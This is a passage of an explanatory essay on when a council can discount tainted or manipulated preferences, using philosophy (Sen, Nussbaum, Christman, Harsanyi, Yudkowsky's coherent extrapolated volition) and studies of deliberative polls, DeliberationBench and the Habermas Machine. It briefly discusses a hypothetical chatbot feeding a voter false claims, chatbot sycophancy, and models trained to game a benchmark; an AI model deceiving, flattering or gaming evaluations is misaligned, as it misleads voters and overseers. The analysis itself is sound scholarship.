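The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum focused more on the deprivation a person has adapted to than on the psychology of the change. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discussed a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows answered this way because they had learned to expect little, not because they were healthier. He argued that after long deprivation, people's capabilities, or what they are actually able to do and be, are a better guide to how they are faring than their desires or contentment.

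Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) turned this into a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and the right to seek work on an equal basis with others. One of the women she describes, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Only men could move up to the better-paid jobs, and she did not complain. Unlike Elster's fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, Jayamma may never have wanted the men's jobs. Nussbaum could still reject Jayamma's acceptance as a reason to keep the kiln's rules, because they denied her an equal chance at work.

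Ewa's lack of interest therefore counts for little on this approach, even if she planned her character with full awareness. If she had instead failed the eyesight test for drivers and then decided that driving was dull, she would still have an adaptive preference in Elster's sense. But Nussbaum would have much less reason to discount it, because nobody had denied her a fair chance.

Anyone using this test needs a list of what people are entitled to, and has to defend it without simply appealing to what people want. An entitlement to equal access to jobs is fairly easy to defend, but it would be much harder to settle whether residents are entitled to drive into town without paying. The test also hardly applies to Bilal or Carla, unless a lack of reliable news is itself a deprivation.

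### Whether the person would accept the history

Christman let the verdict depend on how the person herself would regard the way her preference developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions of his original test. In simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
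- her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of something that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Mele points out that the rationality condition covers only the person's reflection on how the desire developed. It therefore does not address people who acquired a desire sensibly but now hold it for no good reason. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require rationality in the present as well.

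Christman later shifted attention from the process that forms a trait to the trait itself, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. A person fails this later test if learning how a trait arose would alienate her from it, so that she wanted to reject it and resist its effects. An adult who fought her parents over piano lessons and now loves playing could fail the original test but would pass this one. Christman's example is a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question.

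The reflection is hypothetical, so people can pass the test without ever examining themselves. Being able to reflect is not enough, because an unwilling addict may understand his addiction perfectly and still be unable to change.

Ewa passes if she learns why she lost interest in the job and shrugs, but fails if she becomes angry and wants it again. Two women with the same manager and the same history could therefore get opposite verdicts. Bilal passes if he looks at his answers from before and after the leader's speech and says he expects his party to know more about traffic than he does, but fails if he is dismayed and wants to be rid of his new opinion.

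Carla's case fits the test less well because the chatbot changed her beliefs about the charge, not her values. Christman left open in his 1991 article whether his model applies to beliefs, but his later account makes access to minimally accurate information one of the conditions for deciding competently. With the values she had in the earlier example, Carla favours the charge if she thinks it has more than a 50% chance of clearing the traffic. Suppose the chatbot lowered her estimate from 70% to 40%. If the eight true claims alone would have lowered it to 45%, she would have voted no even without the false ones. If they would have lowered it only to 55%, the false claims changed her vote.

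A council can't easily carry out Christman's test, because it would have to tell people where their preferences came from, and that might change the preferences. Christman acknowledges that reflection can be disruptive. In his example, a woman announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her relationship, and her partner may be shaken even if she has decided to stay.

### What the influencer did

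A council can also look at how somebody tried to influence a resident. Advice and argument are usually acceptable, whereas manipulation is not, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) proposed that manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or feelings that fall short of what the manipulators themselves consider ideal for those people. By this account, the car park owner is manipulating Carla if he knows that four of his chatbot's twelve claims are false, but not if he sincerely believes them all, even though she is equally misinformed in both cases.

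This account fits human influencers better than chatbots. A language model may invent a traffic figure even though nobody told it to deceive, and it is unclear whether the model has any ideal of what Carla should believe. An account based on covert influence avoids this difficulty, but under it, an open, confident lie could be acceptable.

The European Union has had to write a legal version of the distinction. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system if all of the following are true:

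- The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

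Even if the car park owner told his chatbot to lie, he might not breach the main prohibition. If Carla would have voted no on the true evidence alone, the lies did not cause her decision. If they did cause it, a regulator would still have to show significant harm, and it isn't obvious that the loss of a road charge qualifies. If the chatbot only made mistakes, it would also be hard to call its techniques purposefully deceptive. The Act separately classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which means it regulates them but does not ban them.

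A breach of Article 5 would be grounds for penalising whoever supplied or used the system, but it wouldn't authorise anyone to discard Carla's vote. Article 5 also doesn't apply to Ewa's manager or Bilal's leader, because neither used an AI system. A wider account of manipulation would cover the leader if he misled his supporters. Ewa's manager probably didn't manipulate her, since he only refused to promote women and may not have cared what she wanted.

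### When following a source is sensible delegation

Bilal may have changed his mind only because his party did, but that doesn't make his new view foolish. He has a job and little time to study traffic forecasts, so he may reasonably leave the question to people who share his aims. The best-known evidence for this defence of following elite cues comes from California, where voters faced five complicated insurance measures in 1988.

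Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed these voters and found that badly informed people could vote much like relatively well-informed ones by using a widely available shortcut, the insurance industry's position on each measure. A driver who wants cheaper insurance can learn a lot from insurers' opposition to a proposal, even if she never reads it. On Proposition 103, backed by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, badly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted within one percentage point of well-informed voters who also knew it. The gap was about 49 points for badly informed voters who did not know it.

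The survey's scoring could count a blank as a correct answer, which understated the difference between badly informed and well-informed voters who knew the industry's position. Without credit for blanks, that difference ranges from 3 to 8 points across the five measures. Badly informed voters who didn't know the industry's position still differ from the well-informed group by 11 to 36 points.

Insurers' opposition helped only voters who knew where it came from. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*, the industry's $60 million advertising campaign convinced many voters outside the Los Angeles area that the measure might raise their rates. In a poll reported by the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988), 81% of people said television commercials had made the insurance issues more confusing, and 15% said more understandable. A voter who recognised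 an advertisement as the industry's could treat it as a reason to vote yes, while a voter who didn't might take it at face value and vote no.

Lupia's comparison also assumes that well-informed voters are better at getting what they want. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested this in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* with a 2008 exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters. The poll asked about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to generate half of their energy from renewable sources by 2025. People who knew that the utilities opposed the proposition voted much like those who knew the basic facts about it. But neither group was more likely than uninformed voters to vote in line with its stated preferences on energy. Most voters voted in line with their preferences whatever they knew, and the main exception was people who favoured renewable energy but voted no.

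Burnett and colleagues suggest that many people vote no as a defence against complicated measures. They also accept that some supporters of renewable energy may have understood that this measure was badly designed. This makes it hard to say which votes were mistakes, which weakens the poll as evidence against shortcuts. The poll still shows that a shortcut can make people vote like informed citizens without making their votes match their preferences any better.

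It makes sense for Bilal to delegate if the leader knows more than he does and either shares his aims or has good reason not to mislead him. Burnett and colleagues describe work by Lupia and McCubbins on how institutions can supply such reasons, for example by punishing lies, making claims easy to verify, or disclosing how much each group spends. Bilal's switch reflects new traffic figures if his leader turned against the charge after seeing them, but it reflects the car park owner's interests if the leader did so after a donation from the owner, and Bilal may never find out about that.

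He also needs some aims of his own to guide his choice of leader. Suppose he has wanted shorter journeys and low household bills since before he joined the party. He can then notice if its policies stop delivering them. But if he also took his aims from the party, as Holcombe's theory of anchor and derivative preferences might suggest, he has no independent way to check whether his trust is deserved.

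#### Competing messages

Hearing from both sides gives voters another check on the sources they follow. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported experiments with adults and students on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They varied the frames people saw. A frame presents an issue by stressing some considerations over others, such as open space or the cost of housing. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and competition between frames changed their influence without eliminating it.

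This is mildly reassuring about the influence of money, since a campaign can buy repetition more easily than a good argument. But Chong and Druckman judged a frame's strength by how persuasive people found it, and people can find false claims persuasive, as Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories showed.

Competition also has to reach the people concerned. Carla heard twelve claims from one side and no reply. Bilal may have heard his leader's opponents but dismissed what they said because he dislikes them. Debate would not have helped Ewa as long as the manager kept his rule. If two rival parties depend on the same donor, they may argue fiercely about everything except what the donor wants to keep out of the debate.

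### Where the verdicts differ

| Test | Ewa, who stopped wanting to drive | Bilal, who followed his leader | Carla, who believed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: adaptive preference | Fails, unless she planned the change | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Colburn: covert influence | Fails if her view depends on not knowing its cause | Fails on the same condition | Unclear, because she knows the source but not the errors |
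| Sen and Nussbaum: deprivation | Fails, even if she planned the change | Mostly doesn't apply | Mostly doesn't apply |
| Christman: acceptance of the history | Depends on her reaction | Depends on his reaction | Doubtful if the false claims decided her vote |
| Manipulation | Passes, if the manager wasn't trying to change her wants | Passes, if the leader was sincere | Fails if the owner knew the claims were false |
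| Article 5 of the AI Act | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Probably not prohibited |
| Sensible delegation | Doesn't apply | Passes, if the leader is informed and trustworthy | Passes only if she had good reason to trust the chatbot |

Ewa can fail both Elster's test and Nussbaum's even though nobody tried to influence her. A ban on manipulation would therefore not help the people Sen and Nussbaum were most concerned about. Carla's case is almost the opposite, because she has lost no opportunity and her values have not changed, but somebody may have lied to her.

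Which test the council should use depends partly on why it is counting preferences. If it wants to know whether driver training would make Ewa better off, her adaptation makes her answer weak evidence. If it wants to know whether the charge will clear the traffic, it matters whether Carla's evidence is true, but not whether the car park owner was sincere. His sincerity matters more if the council claims that residents gave it permission, because consent obtained by a lie is usually weaker than consent based on an honest mistake. If the vote is meant to give everyone an equal say, none of the tests affects the count.

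### When the judging attitudes were shaped too

Most of these tests depend at some stage on what the person would think about her preference, and something shaped that attitude too. Colburn discusses an example by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. A test that relies on this wish would discount her reluctance to wash the dishes because of an attitude that her oppressive upbringing produced. If the test requires a further attitude to judge the wish, it will require another to judge that attitude, and so on without end.

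Christman gives a similar example from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue, but he is still married, and his religious upbringing leads him to interpret his feelings as friendly concern. His emotions are a better guide to what he wants than his reflections are.

Christman replies that self-examination doesn't need to start from an uninfluenced self. It only has to be free of whatever prevents normal self-awareness, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that leaves people almost no chance to question what they learned. A person can then examine one trait at a time while relying on the rest of her character.

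The reply works best when the suspect influence is recent and narrow. Bilal can judge his new view of the charge by his concern for journey times and bills, because the leader's speech did not create that concern. His parents or his schooling did, but that is no reason to distrust it here. So the council can ask whether an influence also produced the standards that a person would use to judge it, without having to trace those standards back to a first cause.

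Lifelong influence is harder to deal with. *Autonomy and Personal History* acknowledges that somebody can manipulate an entire life into a coherent whole. A woman who has heard since childhood that women don't drive buses may calmly approve of everything that led her to believe it. The council can't say that her education was too restrictive without a view about what a decent education includes. Christman's test then depends on the same kind of outside standard as Nussbaum's, although he wanted his to be purely subjective.

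### Disch's objection that politics creates preferences

The political theorist Lisa Disch argues that representation helps to create the groups and preferences that politicians claim to speak for. She objects to the assumption "that citizens form and fix their preferences prior to engaging with political institutions" (*Making Constituencies*, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?*, 2022). Residents of the town may each be annoyed by traffic, for example, but not think of themselves as "motorists" with a shared interest until a campaign addresses them that way.

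Public opinion researchers expect democracies to respond to people's preferences, and they worry about citizens' competence when they find that those preferences depend on context. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) blames the researchers' expectations rather than the citizens. She proposes judging representation by the reflexivity of the whole system, which roughly means whether people can challenge what representatives claim on their behalf.

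If Disch is right, Bilal may never have had a preference before politics influenced him, so the council can't recover one. None of the tests above requires one, though. Ewa's manager refused to promote women and Carla's chatbot made four false claims, and the council can object to both without knowing what Ewa or Carla would have wanted if nothing had influenced them.

Disch's own standard also requires some influences to be better than others. If one party controlled both the town's opinions and its opportunities to object, an absence of objections would prove nothing. People need sources of opposition that the party doesn't control, even though those sources will shape their preferences too. Her argument therefore shifts attention from individual preferences to the conditions in which people form them.

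### The danger of ignoring people

Officials can easily abuse the idea of a tainted preference. A council that wants the charge could describe Bilal as a follower, Carla as a dupe, and itself as the defender of what they would really want. Everybody is subject to some influence, so an official who looks for a reason to discount an opponent will usually find one. Officials could also cite psychological evidence, which Christman reviews, that people misidentify their own motives and explain their successes and failures in self-serving ways. This evidence might suggest that nobody is fit to speak for themselves.

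He answers that there are two reasons to let people speak for themselves. The first is that they know their own minds best, and the psychological evidence weakens this reason. The second is that in a political community it is each person's place to say what she is committed to, whether or not she understands how she came to hold that commitment. If the council discovers that Carla believed four false claims, it learns that her answer is poor evidence about traffic, but it gains no authority to answer for her.

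If a preference fails the test, that is therefore a better reason to act on the influence than to disregard the person. The council can publish corrections to the chatbot's claims, require the leader to disclose his donors, and make the manager accept women as drivers. Opening the job to women doesn't force Ewa to apply, so the council can do it without deciding whether her lack of interest is genuine. The council should also choose the test before it knows the result, as it should the purpose of the vote, and apply the test equally to supporters and opponents of the charge.

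These remedies work less well when the council can't leave both options open. The town either has a road charge or doesn't, and the council may discover the chatbot's false claims only on the morning of the vote. It can postpone the vote if the rules allow, or hold another one later. It can also consider what would be better evidence of residents' wishes than the suspect answers. But if the vote goes ahead, the council still has to count Carla's ballot like any other.

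## Choosing what to count when stated preferences are suspect

Suppose the town next votes on a yearly levy to pay for a bus line. In March, 42% of residents support it. The leader of the largest party then endorses it, and support rises to 55%. A researcher's statistical model estimates that 47% would support it if residents were well informed. The council invites a random sample of residents to spend a weekend discussing the levy, and 52% of them support it at the end.

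The levy needs more than half the votes, so the choice of figure decides the outcome:

| Version of public opinion | Support | Result | Whose judgement affects the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the endorsement | 42% | Fails | Whoever chooses the date |
| After the endorsement | 55% | Passes | The party leader |
| Model of informed opinion | 47% | Fails | The researcher who defines "informed" |
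| After deliberation | 52% | Passes | The organisers who choose the briefing, experts and moderators |

Tests for tainted preferences may give the council reason to distrust the 55%, but they don't show what to use instead. Every substitute shifts some influence from the party leader to somebody else.

### Going back to earlier preferences

The council can use the 42% without judging what residents ought to want, but someone still has to choose the date. Suppose support was 45% in December, rose to 51% in January after a bus company campaigned for the levy, and fell to 42% by March after a motoring group campaigned against it. A councillor who favours the levy can call the motoring group's campaign improper influence and use the January figure, with which the levy would have passed. A councillor who opposes it can use the December or March figure, and both can present their choice as a neutral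 rule about timing.

Something had already influenced residents' preferences at any date we might choose. If Sunstein is right, forty years of wide roads and no buses had already shaped December's answers. Using earlier answers also discards anything residents have learned since. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they must choose between users' initial and later preferences.

If nobody ran a poll in March, the council could estimate the leader's effect by comparing her supporters with other parties' supporters, as researchers did after the Danish party reversals. But this assumes that her endorsement didn't affect the other parties' supporters. If some of them turned against the levy because she endorsed it, the comparison would overstate how much she changed her own supporters' views.

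### Leaving out some motives

The council could instead keep today's preferences but remove the parts that come from bad motives. The political theorist Robert Goodin's essay "Laundering Preferences" (1986) gave this practice its usual name.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi proposed setting aside what he called spurious preferences. Some come from a compulsion, such as a neurotic urge to wash one's hands repeatedly. Others come from self-deception, as when people pretend to have a fashionable taste until they believe they have it. Harsanyi had earlier argued for excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that our moral duties to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

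On this view, the council should ignore a resident's opposition to the levy if he opposes it only because buses would bring in people he despises. But ballots don't record motives, and he is unlikely to volunteer this one. An official would have to infer it from whatever else she knows about him.

The council would also have to decide whether to count residents who copied the leader as they would have answered without her influence, or to leave them out. Suppose these residents account for the whole 13-point rise, and nobody moved the other way. If the council counts them as opponents again, support is 42%. If it leaves them out, 42 of the remaining 87 in every hundred residents support the levy, or about 48%. Now suppose it also leaves out opponents who are merely copying a rival leader. If it finds just four of them in every hundred residents, support becomes 42 out of 83, and the levy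 passes. An official could therefore choose the result by deciding how hard to look for followers on each side.

Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected to a related part of Harsanyi's theory. Harsanyi measured how much people want something partly by the risks they will take to get it. For example, he thought a woman who risked her life escaping a despotic government to go to university must want an education very much. But he also wanted to exclude choices people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath argued that this made the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. An official of the government she fled, for instance, might well call her escape rash.

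The council can often protect people from malice by ruling out certain results in advance, without examining anyone's motives. For instance, it can guarantee that any bus line will serve every neighbourhood on equal terms. Residents can then vote for whatever reasons they like, because no majority can use the levy to exclude people it dislikes.

### Estimating what informed people would want

Harsanyi's main proposal was to replace people's mistaken preferences with their informed ones, which are those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A, and following it still serves his own aim of recovering.

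This definition is harder to apply when a person's aims conflict. A drug addict may enjoy the drug and dread withdrawal, but also fear for his health and family. Harsanyi thought the only way to find out his true interests was to ask what he himself concludes after careful reflection. If he decides to quit and seems serious about it, that is his informed preference, even if he often gives in to the drug. If he decides after equally careful thought that he would be better off not quitting, Harsanyi accepted that too.

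Harsanyi acknowledged that nobody can observe informed preferences directly, because they are theoretical constructs, so the researcher has to estimate them for the levy. She could quiz residents about the bus line, see how the best-informed people in each group vote, and assume that the rest of the group would split the same way if they knew as much. Suppose 60% of residents drive and 40% don't, and that among the best informed, 35% of drivers and 65% of non-drivers support the levy. She would then estimate informed support at 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 65% = 47%.

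Her judgement can affect the result even if she has no opinion about buses. Suppose her quiz asks mainly about costs, and another researcher's asks mainly about pollution. If 75% of the non-drivers who do well on the pollution quiz support the levy, and drivers' support is unchanged, the estimate becomes 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 75 = 51%. Both researchers can defend their quizzes, but the levy passes only with the second.

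The model also assumes that people who learn more would come to agree with similar people who already know more. But informed non-drivers might support the levy for another reason, such as living near the planned route, in which case someone across town could learn every fact in the quiz and still vote no.

#### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind in AI alignment goes much further than correcting factual mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a future superintelligent system should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The system would then act on the wishes that these improved versions of people shared.

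Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A doesn't help him. Considering what Fred would want if he were closer to the person he wishes to be goes beyond correcting such mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred really wants.

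Under the proposal, a strong and consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so the majority does not automatically win. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require more agreement to do something specific than to prevent something. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, it should stop and consult a programmer instead of guessing. By these standards, a 47% to 53% split over a bus levy would probably not justify action. He treated these rules as provisional and said he might abandon the whole idea within a year.

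The programmers do the correcting here, because they write the procedure that works out what everyone would want. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He hoped to limit the programmers' influence by letting the procedure rewrite itself in whatever way humanity would prefer, but he acknowledged that different starting points might lead to different endpoints. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. That would give one person a veto, and he pointed out that a judge from 1800 might have rejected the world of 2000.

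*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* opens by contrasting a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know how a mathematical simulation ends. The scientist knows more, but he has also lived among people who care about such questions. If we imagine the hunter-gatherer "knowing more", we have to choose who teaches him and in what order. A monastery and a university might both make him wiser but leave him wanting different things. Yudkowsky proposes acting only where the possible versions of people agree. That helps if the system considers a wide range of upbringings, but someone first has to decide which to include.

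Yudkowsky was much more cautious about letting humans correct one another. In everyday life, he argued, people should claim to know a friend's real wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. He would not believe a politician who claimed to be carrying out Fred's wishes while Fred himself protested. A council would be making the same kind of claim if it used the 47% to overrule residents who had heard the researcher's case and still supported the levy.

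### Weighing past, present and future selves

Harsanyi's method uses only a person's present preferences, whether actual or informed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how someone should decide when her values have changed or will change. He proposes giving a weight to each of her past, present and future selves and choosing the option with the highest weighted average value. If self *t* has weight *w*ₜ and assigns option *a* the value *u*ₜ(*a*), the option's overall value is the sum of *w*ₜ*u*ₜ(*a*) over all the selves.

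Suppose that in March Bilal would have valued the levy at −3, compared with not having it. After the endorsement he values it at +2. If his present self has weight *w* and his March self has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted total is 2*w* − 3(1 − *w*), or 5*w* − 3. He should support the levy if *w* is above 0.6.

Future selves are harder to include because, as with the road charge, people may come to like whichever policy they get. Bilal might value the levy at +4 if it passes and he comes to rely on the bus, but at −4 if it fails and he buys a bigger car. With equal weights for the three selves, the average is +1 if he counts the future self who takes the bus and about −1.7 if he counts the one who drives, so neither gives him an impartial answer. Future selves are more helpful when they would agree whether or not the levy passes, for example if he would resent the cost even after years of using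 the bus.

In Pettigrew's setting, people choose the weights for their own lives. Bilal might give his earlier self more weight if that self had made sacrifices for something he would now abandon. The council doesn't know such things about its residents, and if it sets the weights for everyone, its own views influence the result. If it gave the polls from before and after the endorsement equal weight, average support would be 48.5% and the levy would fail. It would pass if the later poll had more than about 62% of the weight, so a council that wanted the levy could choose 65% and say that recent opinions deserve more respect.

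### Protecting the conditions instead

Some economists think officials should leave people's preferences alone and improve the conditions in which people form them. Viktor Vanberg argues that people's actual choices should count as long as they are voluntary and informed. Experts may offer information and arguments, but their greater knowledge does not entitle them to overrule anyone. Under this rule the 55% stands, and the council's job is to make sure residents have good information before they vote.

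von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, adds a condition about competition. He accepts that people constantly influence one another's preferences. He still thinks that preferences can normally serve as the measure of people's welfare as long as no one has an "influence monopoly" over them. He compares this to growing up. Parents dominate a small child's preferences, but friends, teachers and others compete with them as the child gets older.

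von Weizsäcker doesn't want the state to inspect the quality of every influence. He points out that a ballot counts whatever caused the voter to fill it in as she did, and that without this rule an election could not produce a definite result. So if Bilal heard the motoring group as well as his leader, his vote raises no problem. If the leader's party owned the town's only source of news, the council should act against the monopoly and still count Bilal's vote.

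This approach doesn't correct individual preferences, so officials have fewer opportunities to substitute their own views. A regulator still has to decide what counts as a monopoly. The town may have five newspapers that share an owner, or thousands of people who consult different chatbots built on the same model. The regulator will see competition if it counts newspapers and chatbots, but may see very little if it counts owners and models.

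Competition and information may also be too weak to undo an influence. In a study by Halpern and colleagues (2013), terminally ill patients chose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. Of the patients whose form already had comfort ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 43% of those whose form had life extension ticked and 66% of those whose form had neither. The researchers then told the patients that chance had decided which box was ticked and let them change their answers. Only two of 132 did.

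The ticked box may have shaped what the patients wanted, and knowing this did not reverse it. Or many of them may have found either kind of care acceptable and seen no reason to choose again. Either way, fully informing patients about the influence barely reduced its effect.

People may therefore also need help weighing what they learn. Extra options and sources can overwhelm them, so they fall back on whatever the form or the leader suggests. The council could simplify the levy documents or offer a short class on how to compare a yearly cost with a yearly benefit. Whoever designs the class would gain some influence over the vote. If the only worked example compares the levy with the cost of running a car, the class will probably help the supporters.

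### Asking people after they have deliberated

The researcher's model predicts what residents would think if they knew more. The council can also give some residents more information and time, and ask them. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Organisers question a random, representative sample of people about a set of policy proposals.
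2. They give the participants balanced briefing materials that they have checked carefully.
3. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups, usually with a moderator.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. They answer the original questions again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

The participants don't have to reach agreement. They each fill in their own questionnaire, so a dissenter can listen to everyone for a weekend without changing their opinion.

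The best-known American example is America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five major issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported that participants' policy views became much less polarised and that participants became less hostile to the other party. Later events under the same name covered climate and energy in 2021, with 962 participants, and democratic reform in 2022, with 582.

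These results suggest that some political disagreement arises because people rarely discuss policy with opponents in a calm setting. They may not extend to every issue. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) notes that the evidence of reduced polarisation concerns complex policy questions rather than symbolic ones that people treat as part of their identity.

#### How much the town can conclude from its 52%

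A deliberative poll has a random margin of error, like any other poll. If 200 residents took part in the town's weekend, the margin on the 52% is about ±7 percentage points. With 523 participants, the number Hewitt and colleagues give for America in One Room in 2019, it would be about ±4 points. A margin of ±2 points would require about 2,400 participants. These figures assume that participants form their opinions independently, but people who spend a weekend in the same small group influence one another, so the true margin is larger.

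The council therefore can't claim that deliberation has shown majority support. It has stronger evidence of change if it asked the same people before and after the weekend, because it can then see who changed their minds and ask them why. If many did so on learning that the bus would run until midnight, the council can tell everyone about the timetable before the vote.

The 52% also raises a problem of authority, because it comes only from the small group who took part in the weekend, while everyone else would have to pay the levy. If the vote is meant to give each resident an equal say, a few hundred people can't vote in place of the rest, however representative they are. They can advise the rest, who then vote.

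### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls to judge the influence of AI systems. They reasoned that people who disagree about which way a chatbot should shift opinions might still agree that deliberation is a fair way to change them. If chatbots shift opinions in the same directions as deliberation, that is some evidence that their influence is acceptable.

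They took 65 proposals from four deliberative polls, including America in One Room and a 2023 forum on chatbots that the Stanford lab ran for Meta, a company that builds them. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person one topic and one of six models:

- GPT-5
- Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Claude Sonnet 4
- Grok 4
- Llama 4 Scout
- DeepSeek V3.1

About three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and nobody had instructed the models to persuade.

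Conversations with the models tended to raise average support for the same proposals that deliberation had. This association was statistically significant for proposals from both the America in One Room events and Meta's forum. The control group showed no such pattern, so the cause was probably discussing the topic rather than using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated some as much more accurate or enjoyable than others.

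The results differed on polarisation. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans, on a 0 to 10 opinion scale, shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. It grew by 0.03 points in the chatbot conversations, too little to distinguish from no change. The overall spread of opinion fell in the deliberative polls but rose by about 0.1 points after the chatbot conversations. The evidence that the chatbots caused this rise is weaker, because the difference from the control group was not statistically significant.

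A small example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the levy's supporters rate it 7 out of 10 on average, and an equal number of opponents rate it 3. After deliberation, the supporters remain at 7 and the opponents move to 4. After talking to a chatbot, the supporters move to 8 and the opponents remain at 3. The overall average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but deliberation narrows the gap between the groups from 4 points to 3, while the chatbot widens it to 5.

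Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might explain the difference. Bilal's neighbours will argue with him, while a chatbot may help him improve the arguments he already has. The experiment did not test this explanation.

#### What a similar shift can show

Hewitt and colleagues list several limits:

- Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials of a deliberative poll, so the standard itself can't be free of bias.
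- The idea that deliberation is a desirable influence comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from the United States.
- Public opinion and the relevant facts change, so old polls go out of date. They left out immigration for this reason.
- A chatbot might sometimes influence people better than deliberation does, and it would be wrong to penalise it for that.

They also advise against training models to score well on the comparison. A model could learn to push people towards the known results of deliberative polls without giving them any reason to change their minds.

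A correlation also doesn't show whether the two influences moved support in the same direction. Suppose deliberation changed support for three proposals by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a chatbot changed it by −3, −2 and −1. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, yet the chatbot lowered support for all three proposals while deliberation raised it. Anyone who uses the method should therefore also check the direction and size of each change.

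Even changes that match exactly could have a shared cause. The experts who write briefing materials and the companies that train chatbots may rely on many of the same publications. If those publications neglected the costs of wind power, the materials and the chatbots might both move people towards wind power for the same bad reason. The comparison is therefore more useful for detecting when a chatbot departs from expert opinion than for detecting errors in expert opinion.

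### AI systems as mediators

AI systems can also take part in the deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group first write their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated vote and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the system produces a revised version.

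Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those human mediators wrote, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together. The results were similar in an online assembly representative of the British population.

Such a system could let thousands of residents deliberate when the town can afford only a few trained moderators, but later evidence suggests that many might not want to. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. When they learned that AI rather than humans would run a deliberation, they were less willing to take part and expected lower quality. If people who distrust AI stay away, the participants will no longer represent the town.

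DeliberationBench's chatbots talked to people one at a time and did not bring their views closer together, whereas the Habermas Machine showed each group a statement that took account of everyone's opinions. A further reason for caution is that the results may differ because of hearing what other people think, rather than because of anything the AI adds. We can't be sure of this from the two studies, because they used different systems, questions and participants.

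A system that searches for statements people will accept can also favour vague ones. Nearly everyone in town could agree that "residents deserve good transport at a fair price", but this doesn't tell the council whether to introduce the levy. And if the system treats agreement as success, it may mildly pressure a minority whose objection is sound. A deliberative poll avoids this by asking each person for an answer without trying to resolve their disagreements.

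### Whether deliberation only changes who does the influencing

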